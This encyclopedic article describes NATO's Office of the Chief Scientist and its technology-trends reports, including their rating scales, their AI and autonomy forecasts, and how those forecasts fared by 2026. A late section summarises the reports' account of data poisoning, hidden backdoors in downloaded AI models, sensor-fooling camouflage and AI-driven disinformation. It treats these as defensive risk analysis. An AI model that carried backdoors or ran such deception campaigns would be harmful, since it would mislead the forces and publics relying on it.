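# NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist and its Science and Technology Trends reports

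## The office, its mandate and how its forecasts are expressed

The Office of the Chief Scientist (OCS) is a small advisory office at NATO headquarters in Brussels. It supports NATO's Chief Scientist and writes the Science and Technology Trends reports. These look twenty years ahead and estimate how artificial intelligence (AI), autonomous systems, quantum technology and other fields may change what armed forces can do. The series began with a 2017 report, followed by editions in 2020, 2023 and 2025, which cover 2020–2040, 2023–2043 and 2025–2045 respectively.

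### The office within NATO's research organisation

The OCS is part of the NATO Science and Technology Organization (STO), the alliance's research body. NATO set up the STO's first precursor, the Advisory Group for Aerospace Research and Development, in 1952 under the engineer and mathematician Theodore von Kármán. The organization's *STO at a Glance* also credits him with founding a second precursor, the Defence Research Group. NATO merged the two in 1998 into the Research and Technology Organization.

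At their 2010 Lisbon summit, the allies decided to reform NATO's agencies. According to NATO's web page *Science and Technology Organization*, the reform merged the Research and Technology Organization with the NATO Undersea Research Centre to form the Science and Technology Organization (STO). The present structure took effect on 1 July 2012. Much of it had already existed under other names, but the Office of the Chief Scientist (OCS) was new. The older bodies had their offices near Paris and on the Italian coast, far from the ambassadors and generals in Brussels. *NATO STO Celebrates 10th Anniversary*, from the trade publisher Halldale, reports that NATO added the OCS so that scientific advice could reach its leadership directly.

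The Science and Technology Board, on which the member nations sit, governs the STO. Under it are three executive bodies:

- the OCS, at NATO headquarters in Brussels;
- the Collaboration Support Office in Paris, which administers the research that scientists from different nations carry out together;
- the Centre for Maritime Research and Experimentation in La Spezia, Italy, which has its own scientists and engineers and operates two research ships.

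NATO pays for only a small part of the research. *Sustaining NATO Technological Advantage*, an undated leaflet from the NATO Science & Technology Organization, puts national spending on the collaborative programme at an estimated €500 million a year, and NATO's own contribution to supporting it at €6.6 million. Government laboratories, universities and companies in the member countries therefore hold most of the knowledge, and the OCS has to gather it from them before it can advise anyone.

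### The Chief Scientist

*KILLION Tom*, the NATO Parliamentary Assembly's biography of the second Chief Scientist, describes three roles for the post. The Chief Scientist chairs the Science and Technology Board and represents it before the Secretary General and the North Atlantic Council, the alliance's highest decision-making body. They are also the senior scientific adviser to NATO's leadership and head the OCS. The Chief Scientist therefore answers to the nations for the coherence of the research programme and tells NATO's leaders what the research means for them.

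The North Atlantic Council makes the appointment. For the current holder it acted on the board's recommendation and set a term of three years, as NATO (2025) announced. Four people have held the post:

| Chief Scientist | Country | In office |
|---|---|---|
| Albert Husniaux | Belgium | 1 July 2012 to 1 October 2016 |
| Thomas Killion | United States | from 1 October 2016 |
| Bryan Wells | United Kingdom | 1 July 2019 to 30 June 2025 |
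| Steen Søndergaard | Denmark | from 1 July 2025 |

Husniaux was a major general in the Belgian Air Force. He had been the last director of NATO's Research and Technology Agency, the executive arm of the old organisation, and NATO (2016) gave him much of the credit for the merger. His dates come from Euro-CASE's *Albert Husniaux*. Killion, an experimental psychologist by training, came from the US Office of Naval Research, where he was director of technology. Wells served for six years, according to dates from the naval news site Seawaves, and both the 2020 and the 2023 reports appeared in that time. Søndergaard began as a researcher in sensors and electronic warfare and directed the Danish Defence Research Center from 2016 to 2025, according to NATO's *Mr Steen Søndergaard* (2025).

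When Søndergaard took office, his stated objectives as chair of the board were to strengthen the effect of research results across all of NATO's "Instruments of Power", which include diplomatic and economic means as well as military ones, and to ensure that the STO's internal reorganisation delivered what the nations expected. In a November 2025 interview, the NATO Defense College's *NATO's Chief Scientist* (2025), he described his advice on carrying out a newly endorsed NATO science and technology strategy. The strategy aims to spot and fund the right technologies early, protect sensitive research from interference, and get new results into use quickly across the alliance. Asked which technologies would matter most in future wars, he singled out AI and biotechnology. He said militaries already use AI to speed up decisions and analyse intelligence, and he expected it soon to be prominent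 in combat simulation and in controlling autonomous systems.

When Wells took over, NATO (2019) also listed the use of research results in decision-making as his first priority, followed by the military relevance of the research programmes. Two successive Chief Scientists have thus started with the same problem of getting existing research to decision-makers.

### The mandate and the office's work

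The STO's 2012 charter provides the authority for the trends reports. A passage quoted in *Science & Technology Trends 2020-2040* (Reding and Eaton, 2020) makes the STO responsible for advising NATO and national leaders on important scientific questions. This advice is to cover "the identification of emerging technologies" and assess what they may mean for the allies' defence. The charter gives this duty to the STO as a whole, but in practice the OCS writes the reports, and Reding and Eaton give it as their address.

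The office's reports are advisory. Reding and Eaton state on the opening pages of their report that it "does not represent the official opinion or position of NATO" or of any government. This is easy to overlook because the chairman of NATO's Military Committee wrote one of the forewords, and seven of the eight technology areas come from a list that allied defence ministers approved in October 2019. The STO itself, however, produced the ratings and dates attached to each technology. When a newspaper or think tank writes that "NATO expects" some technology by 2030, it is usually attributing to the alliance a judgement that no government has endorsed.

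A handful of people do the office's work. According to a 2026 NATO vacancy notice for an analyst, analysts in the Science & Technology Advice Branch follow technology trends continuously and contribute to the periodic trends reports. They draw on the STO's research programmes, other NATO bodies and open sources. The advertised analyst also writes tailored reports for the NATO Defence Planning Process, through which the alliance works out what capabilities its members need to provide, and drafts speaking notes for officials up to the Secretary General. A companion notice is for a post responsible for reports on what technology trends mean for policy. The two notices mention a branch head and three analysts in total. A second branch, Strategy & Policy, drafts the board's guidance for the STO, according to another NATO notice.

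Apart from the trends series, the office issues Chief Scientist Reports on single subjects. The first covered research on the integration of women in the armed forces, and *NATO STO Highlights 2021*, published by the NATO Science & Technology Organization (STO), lists it among that year's advice to leadership. Another, on the verification of nuclear disarmament, came out in July 2024 at a meeting in Geneva of the parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. According to the STO's *2024 NATO STO Highlights*, it summarised the STO's work since 2020 and focused on how verification relates to trust, a subject for both social scientists and physicists. In October 2024 the STO also launched a grants programme in the Chief Scientist's name, which funds studies of emerging topics, including technology foresight.

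Much of the office's advice is never published, and demand for it has outgrown the staff. In November 2024 Wells proposed a standing pool of outside experts, which the STO established in 2025. In *NATO Chief Scientist's Pool of Experts 2026*, Rønning (2026) invited nominations for that year in eight areas: cognitive warfare, electronics and electromagnetics, energy and propulsion, hypersonics, next-generation communication networks, novel materials, nuclear deterrence and synthetic biology. National representatives or the La Spezia centre nominate candidates, who need NATO Secret clearance and commit to an average of five days a year for three years. The nominating country controls its expert's time, but in urgent cases the OCS may telephone the expert first and inform the country afterwards.

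The papers that Rønning circulated explain why the office needed this. Its small advice team normally searches the STO's research database and the La Spezia centre's reports for evidence, but sometimes finds nothing recent on the subject. The Secretary General's office once gave the team two days to advise on technology trends that might affect policy over the following six to nine months. A trends report that looks to 2040 is of limited help with such a question, and the office's daily work is much shorter-term.

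### How the reports express a forecast

Reding and Eaton write that this kind of foresight only offers a context for thinking about the future and does not try to predict it in detail. Their tables are still quite specific. Each line names a technology and gives a rating of its military effect, its present maturity and a year. Readers need to know five terms to understand these entries.

**Emerging and disruptive technologies (EDTs)** are the technology areas that NATO officially expects to change defence greatly; the list has changed since 2019. Reding and Eaton call a technology *emerging* if they expect it to mature between 2020 and 2040 and it is either not yet in wide use or of unclear effect on defence. They call it *disruptive* if they expect it to have a major or even revolutionary effect on NATO in the same period. A technology can be one without being the other. The 2020 report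 classes hypersonic weapons, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound, as mainly disruptive because they build on decades of earlier work.

A **technology focus area** is a subdivision of an EDT. "Artificial intelligence" is too broad for a single rating, so Reding and Eaton split it into advanced algorithms, applied AI, and human-machine symbiosis (people and AI systems working closely together), and rate each one.

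**Impact** is the expected improvement in military performance. Performance here can mean speed, range, accuracy, lethality, survivability, cost, reliability or any other characteristic that defines a capability. The scale has three steps:

| Impact | Improvement in performance |
|---|---|
| Moderate | 10–50% |
| High | 50–100% |
| Revolutionary | more than 100%, or a task previously thought impractical or impossible |

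If a radar detects aircraft at 100 kilometres, a new technology that raised this to 130 kilometres would have a moderate impact, one that raised it to 180 kilometres a high impact, and one that raised it beyond 200 kilometres a revolutionary impact. A technology that let a radar do something no radar had done before would also be revolutionary, whatever the radar's range. This second criterion doesn't depend on a number, which matters a good deal for AI because many uses of AI have no earlier figure to double. Reding and Eaton call their definition "somewhat subjective and imprecise", and the percentages make the scale look more like a measurement than it is. The ratings come from earlier trend studies, workshops and the STO's own technology monitoring.

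**Technology readiness level (TRL)** describes how mature a technology is, on a scale from 1 to 9 devised by the American space agency NASA. At TRL 1 researchers have observed and reported the basic principles. At TRL 3 they have a proof of concept, and at TRL 4 the components work together in a laboratory. At TRL 6 a model or prototype has worked in conditions that resemble real use, and at TRL 9 the finished system has worked in actual operations. Emerging technologies are usually between TRL 1 and TRL 5. The steps vary in length, and a technology can stall at any of them for reasons of cost, law or ethics as well as engineering.

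**Horizon** is the year by which the authors expect the technology to be fully mature. Full maturity most naturally means TRL 9, although the definition does not specify this. A horizon has no probability or range of years attached. In the 2020 tables for data, AI, autonomy, space and hypersonics, every horizon is 2025, 2030 or 2035, so the dates are best read as rounded to the nearest five years. This makes the forecasts hard to score. If a technology with a 2030 horizon matures in 2032, the tables provide no basis for deciding whether the forecast was wrong.

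In the 2020 report, for example, applied AI has an impact of "revolutionary", a TRL of 6 and a horizon of 2030. Its rating for public attention is "expectation", which means that publicity and discussion were still growing. Reding and Eaton thus judged that practical uses of AI had reached the stage of prototypes working in realistic conditions. They expected these uses to be fully mature by about 2030, and either to more than double some aspect of military performance or to enable something that had not been possible.

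A single TRL for so wide an area can only be a kind of average. Reding and Eaton write that AI algorithms were by then deeply embedded in modern technology, and an algorithm in everyday use is well past the prototype stage. Other military uses of AI were barely past laboratory research. Reding and Eaton warn that sub-technologies may develop very differently from the group they belong to. A planner choosing between AI for sorting satellite images and AI for steering a drone, for example, would get the same three entries for both.

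## The 2020–2040 report and its forecasts

Reding and Eaton published their report in March 2020. It replaced the 2017 report, which had covered twelve technology areas, including social media, soldier systems and unmanned aircraft. The new report gave quantum technology, biotechnology and space their own headings, which they had lacked in 2017, and dropped the heading for social media.

The new report was meant as background for NATO's roadmap on emerging and disruptive technologies (EDTs). Reding and Eaton wanted decision-makers to understand why each technology mattered, how it might develop, and what it could mean for the alliance in the short, medium and long term. They looked for technologies that were likely to arrive within twenty years at an affordable cost, would seriously challenge allied forces, and would affect decisions about capabilities or plans. NATO intended the report for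 leaders and opinion-makers as well as specialists. At the launch, Mircea Geoană, then Deputy Secretary General, said the report would guide research at NATO and in the member countries.

### Where the ratings came from

Much of the report's material already existed inside the STO. Its expert panels had written almost 100 Technology Watch Cards, short assessments of how mature a piece of science is and what it could do for NATO or its opponents. The cards were current as of February 2019, about a year before publication. The STO also runs von Kármán Horizon Scans, in which specialists and senior officers study one subject for two to six months. By then it had scanned laser weapons, quantum technologies and 3D optical imaging.

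In 2018 the STO held two unclassified workshops for scientists and military staff from NATO and partner countries. The participants used "Conjecture Cards", each a short sketch of a possible future capability, such as finding any submarine at any depth anywhere on Earth. They named ten technologies, including energy, sensors and "assured connectivity". The eight fields in the published report differ from these ten and mostly follow the ministers' list. Reding and Eaton write that their work and that list informed each other.

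The rest came from published foresight studies and national research plans. The appendix on AI relies heavily on the 2020 budget request of DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency.

The rating for public attention has a different origin. Gartner, a business research company, publishes a "hype cycle", a curve on which new technologies rise to a peak of inflated expectations, fall into disillusionment and, if they survive, climb slowly to ordinary productive use. Reding and Eaton considered the exact placement of a technology on this curve problematic and kept only five broad stages:

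- trigger (a new discovery);
- expectation (growing publicity);
- disillusionment (people explore the limits);
- enlightenment (people understand the uses);
- productivity (mature application).

The report assigned stages using Gartner's assessments, other studies and the volume of Google searches since 2004 for topics such as big data and graphene, averaged over twelve months to smooth out spikes from passing news. As the report acknowledges, the search curves do not have the shape of Gartner's curve, because a search counts as attention whether the searcher is hopeful or alarmed. The stage also reveals little about the technology itself. Hypersonic weapons, for example, are at "trigger", although research on them goes back seventy years.

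Reding and Eaton describe each source in an appendix, but they set out no rule for weighing one against another and rarely record where experts disagreed, so it is hard to reconstruct how they combined the sources into a single rating. They claim only "some evidence" that such studies succeed within broad time horizons, and they cite one paper for this, Kott and Perconti's *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (2018).

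### Which fields would change first

Reding and Eaton divided the eight fields by timing. Data, AI, autonomy, space and hypersonics had long been in development, and they expected these fields either to be disrupting military capabilities already or to do so significantly within five to ten years. They expected quantum technology, biotechnology and new materials to take ten to twenty years to have their full effect on armed forces.

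The horizons fit this division poorly. Of the 11 technology focus areas in the three slower fields, eight have a horizon of 2030 or earlier, including synthetic biology and quantum-based navigation at 2025. The horizons and the division could both be right, because a technology may mature years before armed forces have bought it and learned to use it, but in that case the horizon isn't the date a defence planner most needs.

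Reding and Eaton expected the largest disruption of the following ten years to come from data, AI and autonomy in combination. Cheap sensors and uncrewed vehicles produce far more data than analysts can read. AI sorts the data, and the results guide commanders and the vehicles, which then collect more. A force that completes this loop faster than its opponent has what Reding and Eaton call a "decision advantage". Here the ratings do agree with the text. Of the report's 27 focus areas, seven are rated as having a revolutionary impact, and six of those are in these three fields.

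| Field | Technology focus area | Impact | Public attention | TRL | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Advanced analytics | Revolutionary | Expectation | 4 | 2025 |
| Data | Communications | High | Enlightenment | 6 | 2030 |
| Data | Advanced decision making | Revolutionary | Disillusionment | 6 | 2025 |
| Data | Sensors | High | Expectation | 4 | 2030 |
| AI | Advanced algorithms | Revolutionary | Expectation | 4 | 2030 |
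| AI | Applied AI | Revolutionary | Expectation | 6 | 2030 |
| AI | Human-machine symbiosis | High | Trigger | 4 | 2035 |
| Autonomy | Autonomous systems | Revolutionary | Expectation | 6 | 2025 |
| Autonomy | Human-machine teaming | Revolutionary | Trigger | 4 | 2030 |
| Autonomy | Autonomous behaviour | High | Expectation | 4 | 2030 |
| Autonomy | Countermeasures | High | Disillusionment | 5 | 2025 |

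Reding and Eaton add a caution that more data and better algorithms will not necessarily lead to better decisions.

### Artificial intelligence

Reding and Eaton expected AI to reach armed forces mostly as a component of other systems. They thought logistics was suited to early adoption, because predicting breakdowns and managing spare parts are much the same problem in an army as in a company. Sensors with built-in AI could process what they record and send only the result, which would reduce radio traffic. AI would also recommend courses of action to commanders and help medics in the field with unfamiliar injuries.

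The first technical obstacle was that most existing applications were brittle. A system learns from large, carefully prepared data sets and may fail when the world differs from them. An opponent can exploit this by feeding in deceptive data, or by making small changes to an input that lead the system to a wrong recommendation. The second obstacle was explainability, meaning whether people can find out why a system gave a particular answer. NATO would need to know that the advice was trustworthy and fitted each nation's rules of engagement, but the companies that build the systems might resist explaining them in order to protect their intellectual property. An alliance has the further difficulty that its members test and approve such systems by different standards.

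Reding and Eaton treated deepfakes, which are synthetic recordings of real people, as a present danger, writing that the use of AI to create false narratives was "not a question for the future but a reality today". They expected speech synthesis to become good enough to imitate friendly and enemy personnel over communications links, and they expected social media bots to spread such material widely. Their Conjecture Cards also include the use of deepfakes to destroy trust in an adversary's communications.

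*Science & Technology Trends 2020–2040* describes AI's unpredictable behaviour as both a strength and a liability. As an example of the strength, it cites a program that taught itself the board game Go and found new strategies. In a weapon, the same unpredictability means that the side using it may not foresee what it will do. Adversaries with fewer legal and ethical limits might accept that risk. They could hand AI the whole "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, either to act faster or because they had lost contact with the weapon.

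### Artificial general intelligence

Reding and Eaton thought AGI was unlikely before 2040 and called it a "potentially impossible" technical challenge. They gave little evidence for this view. They observed that more than sixty years of research had not produced AGI, and they cited a single source, a 2018 story by James Vincent on the news site The Verge about when leading researchers expected it.

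By late 2026 AI could do intellectual work that very few people can do. In October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions to, or progress on, 372 mathematical problems, and a day later it withdrew three of them over a sign error (Retraction Watch, 2026). In December a team of Google DeepMind's AI agents, guided by the mathematician Carlo Pagano, proved one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture in number theory, according to Radar Digital (2026).

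Human-level general intelligence also includes the ability to do ordinary paid work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) measured how often AI agents completed real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic published scores of 41.3% for its Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both its Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The best score rose more than sixteenfold in thirteen months, though the best model still fell short on nearly three in five projects.

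Models still fail at things that people find easy. For *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Kelly and colleagues collected 544 questions that are easy for people, built from ones that at least one model had got wrong. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of a question, their average was 86%. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers.

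*EarthRecord* (2026), a test of AI agents on four decades of satellite imagery, found similarly uneven performance on a task close to military intelligence work. Each model tried 226 questions three times. Claude Opus 5.5 reached the right conclusion all three times on 193 questions, once or twice on 13, and never on 20. The six leading models had mixed results on 11 to 28 questions each, and such results were most common where the model had to produce a map. This inconsistency is a form of the brittleness that Reding and Eaton described.

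None of this refutes the forecast, which has more than thirteen years left. But "potentially impossible" now looks much too strong, and the sixty years without success were a poor guide to the progress of the six years that followed. Whether AGI arrives before 2040 will also depend on the test for it, which Reding and Eaton never specified. If the test is doing most intellectual work as well as a professional, a model may well pass before then. No system is yet close to reliably doing everything that people do, including in the physical world, and the evidence from mathematics and freelance projects gives little idea of when one might be.

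### Autonomous systems

Reding and Eaton define autonomy as a system's ability to respond to uncertain situations by composing and choosing its own courses of action. Autonomy ranges from full human control to full independence. For the near term, they thought full autonomy practical only for simple tasks, such as a helicopter flying part of a supply run on its own. They expected semi-autonomous systems to matter more in the short and medium term, and the soldier working with them to "retain control and ultimately, final decision-making authority". Keeping humans in control had drawbacks, since the remotely operated systems of the time needed more personnel and gave their operators more to attend to.

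Reding and Eaton expected greater gains from swarms, large groups of cheap vehicles that coordinate among themselves and can keep operating after losing members. They expected a defender to spend more time, energy and money stopping a swarm than the attacker spent sending it, and warned that existing countermeasures did not scale to such numbers. They cited the 2019 attack on Saudi oil facilities as evidence that non-state groups could already use limited swarming. Their claims about autonomous systems were inconsistent. In the main text they wrote that these systems would make every soldier act as a company, but in the appendix they wrote that each would act as a squad, which is roughly a tenth the size.

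Reding and Eaton set a horizon of 2025 for autonomous systems and expect them to be "omnipresent" in allied operations by 2025 and beyond. Elsewhere, however, they expect fully autonomous systems to develop more slowly than people anticipated, perhaps causing growing disillusionment. Whether the forecast came true therefore depends on which passage is used to judge it.

The war in Ukraine fits the second passage better. By 2025 both sides were using some drones that lock on to a target the operator has picked and steer themselves over the last stretch, so they can still hit it if jamming cuts the radio link. These drones have worked in combat, which is the top of the TRL scale. But the software takes over only the steering, after a person has made the most important decision, so the drones are well short of machines that choose among courses of action. The 2025 horizon was therefore right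 only for partial autonomy, and the expectation that humans would keep the final decision was broadly right for these drones. Because Ukraine is not a NATO member, its experience shows that the technology works but doesn't show that allied forces had adopted it.

### The other five fields

The remaining forecasts are below, by horizon, with the impact rating in brackets.

| Field | 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | 2040 |
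|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space | Platforms (moderate) | Operations (moderate) | Sensors (high) | – |
| Hypersonics | Platforms and propulsion (high) | Countermeasures (high) | – | – |
| Quantum | Precision navigation (high) | Communication (high) | Information science (revolutionary) | Sensors (moderate) |
| Biotechnology | Bioinformatics (moderate); synthetic biology (high) | Human augmentation (high); medical countermeasures (high) | – | – |
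| Materials | Additive manufacturing (moderate) | Energy storage (moderate) | – | Novel materials (high) |

In space, Reding and Eaton expected commercial companies and the data they sell to dominate the next twenty years. Launches would become cheaper and satellites smaller, and NATO's growing reliance on satellites would make anti-satellite weapons more dangerous. In biotechnology, they predicted drugs, implants and exoskeletons that would change what it means to be a soldier. In materials, they rated additive manufacturing (3D printing) at TRL 7, the most mature entry in the report, and novel materials such as graphene at TRL 2, the least mature.

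Quantum technology exploits the behaviour of matter at the scale of atoms. A general-purpose quantum computer could break much of today's encryption, but Reding and Eaton estimated that it would need more than 10,000 qubits, its basic units. By their count, the best machines of 2020 had 53 and 73. They thought general quantum computing was at least 15 to 20 years from being widely available. The experts in the STO's own horizon scan were even less certain and gave a range of 15 to 50 years. The ratings list quantum information science, which covers computing, under 2035, the earliest year in that range, and don't show that the range extended to 2070.

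The ratings for quantum sensors are too low if the report's text is right. Reding and Eaton write that these sensors could make the oceans transparent and stealth aircraft obsolete, yet they rate the impact as moderate.

Reding and Eaton were more definite about hypersonics, and expected the United States to field its first systems by 2025. They concentrated on glide vehicles and cruise missiles. A rocket carries a glide vehicle to high altitude, where it separates and glides without power, manoeuvring as it goes. A cruise missile flies lower and has an air-breathing engine. Glide vehicles are hard to stop because they spend much of their flight too high for ordinary air defences and too low for interceptors that work in space, on a path the defender cannot easily predict. Russia and China had both reported hypersonic weapons in service by the end of 2019, although Reding and Eaton noted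 that the weapons' true status was disputed.

The first American hypersonic weapon was the Army's Dark Eagle, a ground-launched missile with a glide vehicle and a reported range of 1,725 miles, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Army's Long-Range Hypersonic Weapon (LRHW)* (2026). In 2021, a unit in Washington state received everything but the missiles. These were due in autumn 2023, but several aborted tests delayed them, Defense News (2025) reported. The forecast date of 2025 was two years later than the planned delivery, and the delays took up those two years.

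In mid-December 2025 the Army still expected to field the weapon by the end of the month, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Army Says It’s On Track to Deploy First US Hypersonic Weapon* (2025), but it missed that date. On 18 March 2026 Lieutenant General Frank Lozano, who runs the Army's missile programmes, said the first battery was "within a few weeks" of being fully equipped, according to Bloomberg Government's *Army ‘Very Close’ to Fully Fielding First US Hypersonic Missile* (2026). By 25 November he had called it "fully fielded" in an interview with Breaking Defense, which Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) relayed.

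The forecast was therefore wrong by less than a year, a small error given the weapon's history. But a horizon is supposed to mark full maturity, which is a stricter standard than equipping a battery with missiles. In December 2025 the Pentagon's test office told Bloomberg Government that Dark Eagle had not yet proved effective and maintainable in rigorous operational testing.

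## The 2023–2043 report and what it changed

The next edition, *Science & Technology Trends 2023-2043*, appeared in two volumes in March 2023. Reding, Martín Blanco and colleagues (2023) describe it as an update of the 2020 report, and they kept the earlier scales and much of the text. Volume 1, the overview, summarises the findings and discusses the political and social trends around them. Volume 2, the analysis, explains the method and has an appendix on each technology area.

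The number of areas rose from eight to ten. At the launch on 22 March, Mircea Geoană pointed to two additions (NATO, 2023). One was energy and propulsion, which allied leaders had put on the official list of EDTs the year before. The STO itself added the other, electronics and electromagnetics, which covers antennas, microchips, lasers and directed-energy weapons. Reding and colleagues divided the ten areas into 44 technology focus areas, up from 27 in 2020.

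They also dropped the rating for public attention because they believed it added little to the technology readiness level (TRL). The rating had relied partly on Gartner's assessments, which are meant for business readers and look only two to ten years ahead.

### The survey

For this edition, the OCS directly surveyed the STO's network of about 5,000 scientists, engineers and analysts. The survey ran from early September to early November 2022, and about 8% of the network, or roughly 400 people, replied. They rated only the fields in which they had experience or interest. For each focus area, they could choose from three impact ratings, five TRL bands and four periods in which the technology might mature.

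Reding and colleagues call the response rate average for an external survey of this kind, although the people surveyed were the STO's own collaborators. Who answered matters more than how many did, because people usually have some faith in the technology they work on. When a survey lets them choose their fields, the results reflect a good deal of that faith.

The 400 were also spread thinly across ten fields. The report shows the answers only in charts, but the scales indicate roughly how many there were. The impact scales end at 150 answers for data, 120 each for AI and autonomy, 60 for quantum technology and 40 for biotechnology. Each impact rating in biotechnology therefore came from about 40 people at most.

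The results hardly separate one technology from another. Of the 44 focus areas, 39 have a "high" impact, the middle option, five are "revolutionary" and none is "moderate". The 2020 report had seven revolutionary, fourteen high and six moderate ratings, so it was more help to a planner deciding what to fund first. The last period available in the 2023 report was "2035 or later", a strange choice for a report that looks to 2043, because it groups a technology due in 2036 with one that may never arrive.

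### STEAM and the table-top exercise

The second new source was the Science and Technology Ecosystem Analysis Model (STEAM), which the OCS built with the NATO Communications and Information Agency. It uses AI to sort research publications by subject so analysts can see how fast a subject is growing and who is working on it. Its collection holds more than seven million documents and 200 million abstracts.

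By STEAM's count, AI made up 7.9% of publications in the tracked technology areas in 2018 and 14.2% in 2021. The United States produced the most papers on advanced AI and on AI applications, with China second in both. But the collection includes only English-language texts and no patents, so it probably understates China's work. Reding and colleagues call the analysis "more indicative than definitive".

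The sorting of papers looks unreliable. "Counter AI" means attacking an opponent's AI systems and protecting one's own, yet the most common terms in the papers under that heading include "coronavirus", "microbiome" and "mouse". Those for space technology include "supernova" and "galaxy". The share of papers on counter AI roughly tripled between 2018 and 2021, and some of that growth is probably medical research from the pandemic. The text also gives a total of "more than 656,000" AI publications for the four years, but the yearly figures add up to about 745,000.

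The third source was the Disruptive Technologies Table-Top Exercise, which the STO held online on 8 and 9 February 2021. More than 200 people took part, including officers, policy-makers, procurement staff, academics and engineers from industry. They worked in groups of eight to fourteen, and each group played one of four scenarios. Together the scenarios covered collective defence, crisis management and cooperative security. Each group considered what every technology would do for every military capability, from supply to command. The technologies were presented on 27 cards, and players could add cards for anything they thought was missing.

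An exercise like this is a reasonable way to find out whether a technology would be useful in a particular situation, but not when it will be ready or whether it will work.

### How much the report depends on the last one

The 27 cards came from the 2020 report. Dale Reding was the first author of both editions, and he and his colleagues write that the impact ratings rest mainly on the 2020 results and on the survey. Agreement between the two editions is therefore only weak confirmation of the first. Their disagreements are more informative, because they suggest that the people who answered the survey in 2022 did not accept the earlier figure.

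The new edition moved some forecasts to later dates. The defence analyst Lindley-French (2023), in *NATO Technology Trends 2023-2043*, quotes the new edition's forecast that major disruption of military capabilities is "either already ongoing" or will have considerable effect within five to ten years. Reding and Eaton had written almost the same sentence in 2020, with the same interval. The end of the forecast period therefore moved from 2030 to 2033, and the forecast could never be tested if every edition renewed the interval.

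### AI and autonomous systems

The table gives the 2023 ratings for AI and autonomy, with the horizon of the nearest equivalent in 2020.

| Field | Technology focus area | Impact | TRL | Horizon | Horizon in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Advanced AI | Revolutionary | 3–4 | 2035 or later | 2030 |
| AI | Applications | High | 5–6 | 2025–2030 | 2030 |
| AI | Counter AI | Revolutionary | 3–4 | 2030–2035 | – |
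| AI | Human-machine symbiosis | Revolutionary | 3–4 | 2035 or later | 2035 |
| Autonomy | Enhanced systems | High | 5–6 | 2025–2030 | 2025 |
| Autonomy | Human-machine teaming | High | 3–4 | 2030–2035 | 2030 |
| Autonomy | Countermeasures | High | 3–4 | 2030–2035 | 2025 |

The 2023–2043 report pushed back the horizon for advanced AI by at least five years and lowered the rating of AI applications from "revolutionary" to "high". Its survey closed in early November 2022, a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November. "Advanced AI" has no testable definition, so nobody can prove the new date wrong. But given what AI could do by late 2026, the experts seem to have revised their estimate in the wrong direction.

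The appendix on AI never mentions large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, which learn from huge amounts of text how to write and answer questions. Transformers, the type of neural network these models use, appear only in parentheses under an older design. Reding and colleagues did write that language processing had reached human-level performance. They also listed generating images from text among AI's more exciting applications, and used an image generator, Stable Diffusion, for many of their illustrations. But they expected the next advance to come from systems that combine machine learning with explicit reasoning and need less data, whereas large language models succeeded with far more data and computing power.

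The timing is only a partial excuse. OpenAI had published GPT-3, a direct ancestor of ChatGPT, in 2020, and the report's bibliography includes sources consulted as late as February 2023. STEAM could not have helped much because its AI figures stop in 2021.

The appendix also leaves out the 2020 judgement that artificial general intelligence might be impossible. It describes the newest methods as moving toward general AI, but gives no date.

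No focus area in autonomy kept its revolutionary rating. Reding and colleagues still expected autonomous systems to be "omnipresent" in allied operations, but they dropped the 2025 date. They also still expected semi-autonomous systems to matter more at first, partly because machines cope badly with situations nobody has planned for and are poor at judging when a situation is urgent enough to call for a human.

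The most striking change is in the rating for countermeasures against drones. The TRL fell from 5 to 3–4, and the horizon moved from 2025 to 2030–2035. The experts had probably watched months of drone warfare in Ukraine by then and judged the defences against a harder task, since the defences themselves can't have become less mature in three years. Reding and colleagues repeat the 2020 warning that existing countermeasures do not scale to swarms.

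This creates a difficulty over human control that the report doesn't resolve. Reding and colleagues state that human judgement over targeting and firing is "still the main operating concept", and that there is no international consensus on lethal autonomous weapons. They also expect fights between swarms to be too fast for people to control, with AI running the defence from detection to interception. If both are true, a force must either accept losses while a person decides or let the machine fire. Their scale of autonomy is no help, because SAE International, an engineering association, devised it for cars. Its levels describe such things as lane-keeping and self-parking. (The report explains the initials as "System Autonomy Entrusted".)

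### Threats in the information domain

The 2020 report already treated deepfakes as a present danger. The 2023 edition also describes how AI could automate most of a disinformation campaign. Software would analyse large numbers of social media posts to gauge an audience's feelings, then produce text, audio or video tailored to them, and automated accounts would spread the result. One of the report's Conjecture Cards describes a scenario in which this is done in real time to selected individuals.

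Reding and colleagues connect such campaigns with cognitive warfare, the attempt to change how an opponent's population and leaders think and decide. They cite a Chinese concept, "intelligentized warfare", which aims to control the enemy's will. In their view, opponents had already begun to pit AI systems against one another, mainly over disinformation, with one side's AI producing false material and the other's trying to detect it. They give no evidence of how many people such material persuades, so the appendix is stronger evidence that these campaigns are possible than that they work.

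Other attacks target the AI itself. In data poisoning, an attacker corrupts the examples from which a system learns. A force that downloads a ready-made model may also acquire a hidden backdoor, a flaw that stays inactive until a particular input triggers it. An opponent can thus prepare the attack in peacetime, long before an operation. Later, special camouflage may be enough to mislead a sensor. The victim may not notice, because the system's reasoning is often opaque even when it works properly.

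The damage then depends on how far people trust the system. Commanders may accept advice because it comes from a machine, which is called automation bias, or they may ignore good advice. Reding and colleagues call trust "the Achilles heel of human-machine teaming". They propose systems that explain their recommendations and indicate their limits, together with common NATO procedures for testing AI before operations. They acknowledge that such testing conflicts with letting a system keep learning in the field, which helps it adapt but also makes it differ somewhat from the version NATO approved.

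These warnings have held up better than the dates. They apply to any system that learns from data and gives advice, including large language models, even though they were written without such models in mind.

### Revisions in the other fields

In the table, each cell gives the 2020 value first.

| Field | Technology focus area | TRL | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum | Communication | 5 → 3–4 | 2030 → 2030–2035 |
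| Quantum | Computing and information science | 4 → 3–4 | 2035 → 2035 or later |
| Quantum | Sensors | 3 → 3–4 | 2040 → 2035 or later |
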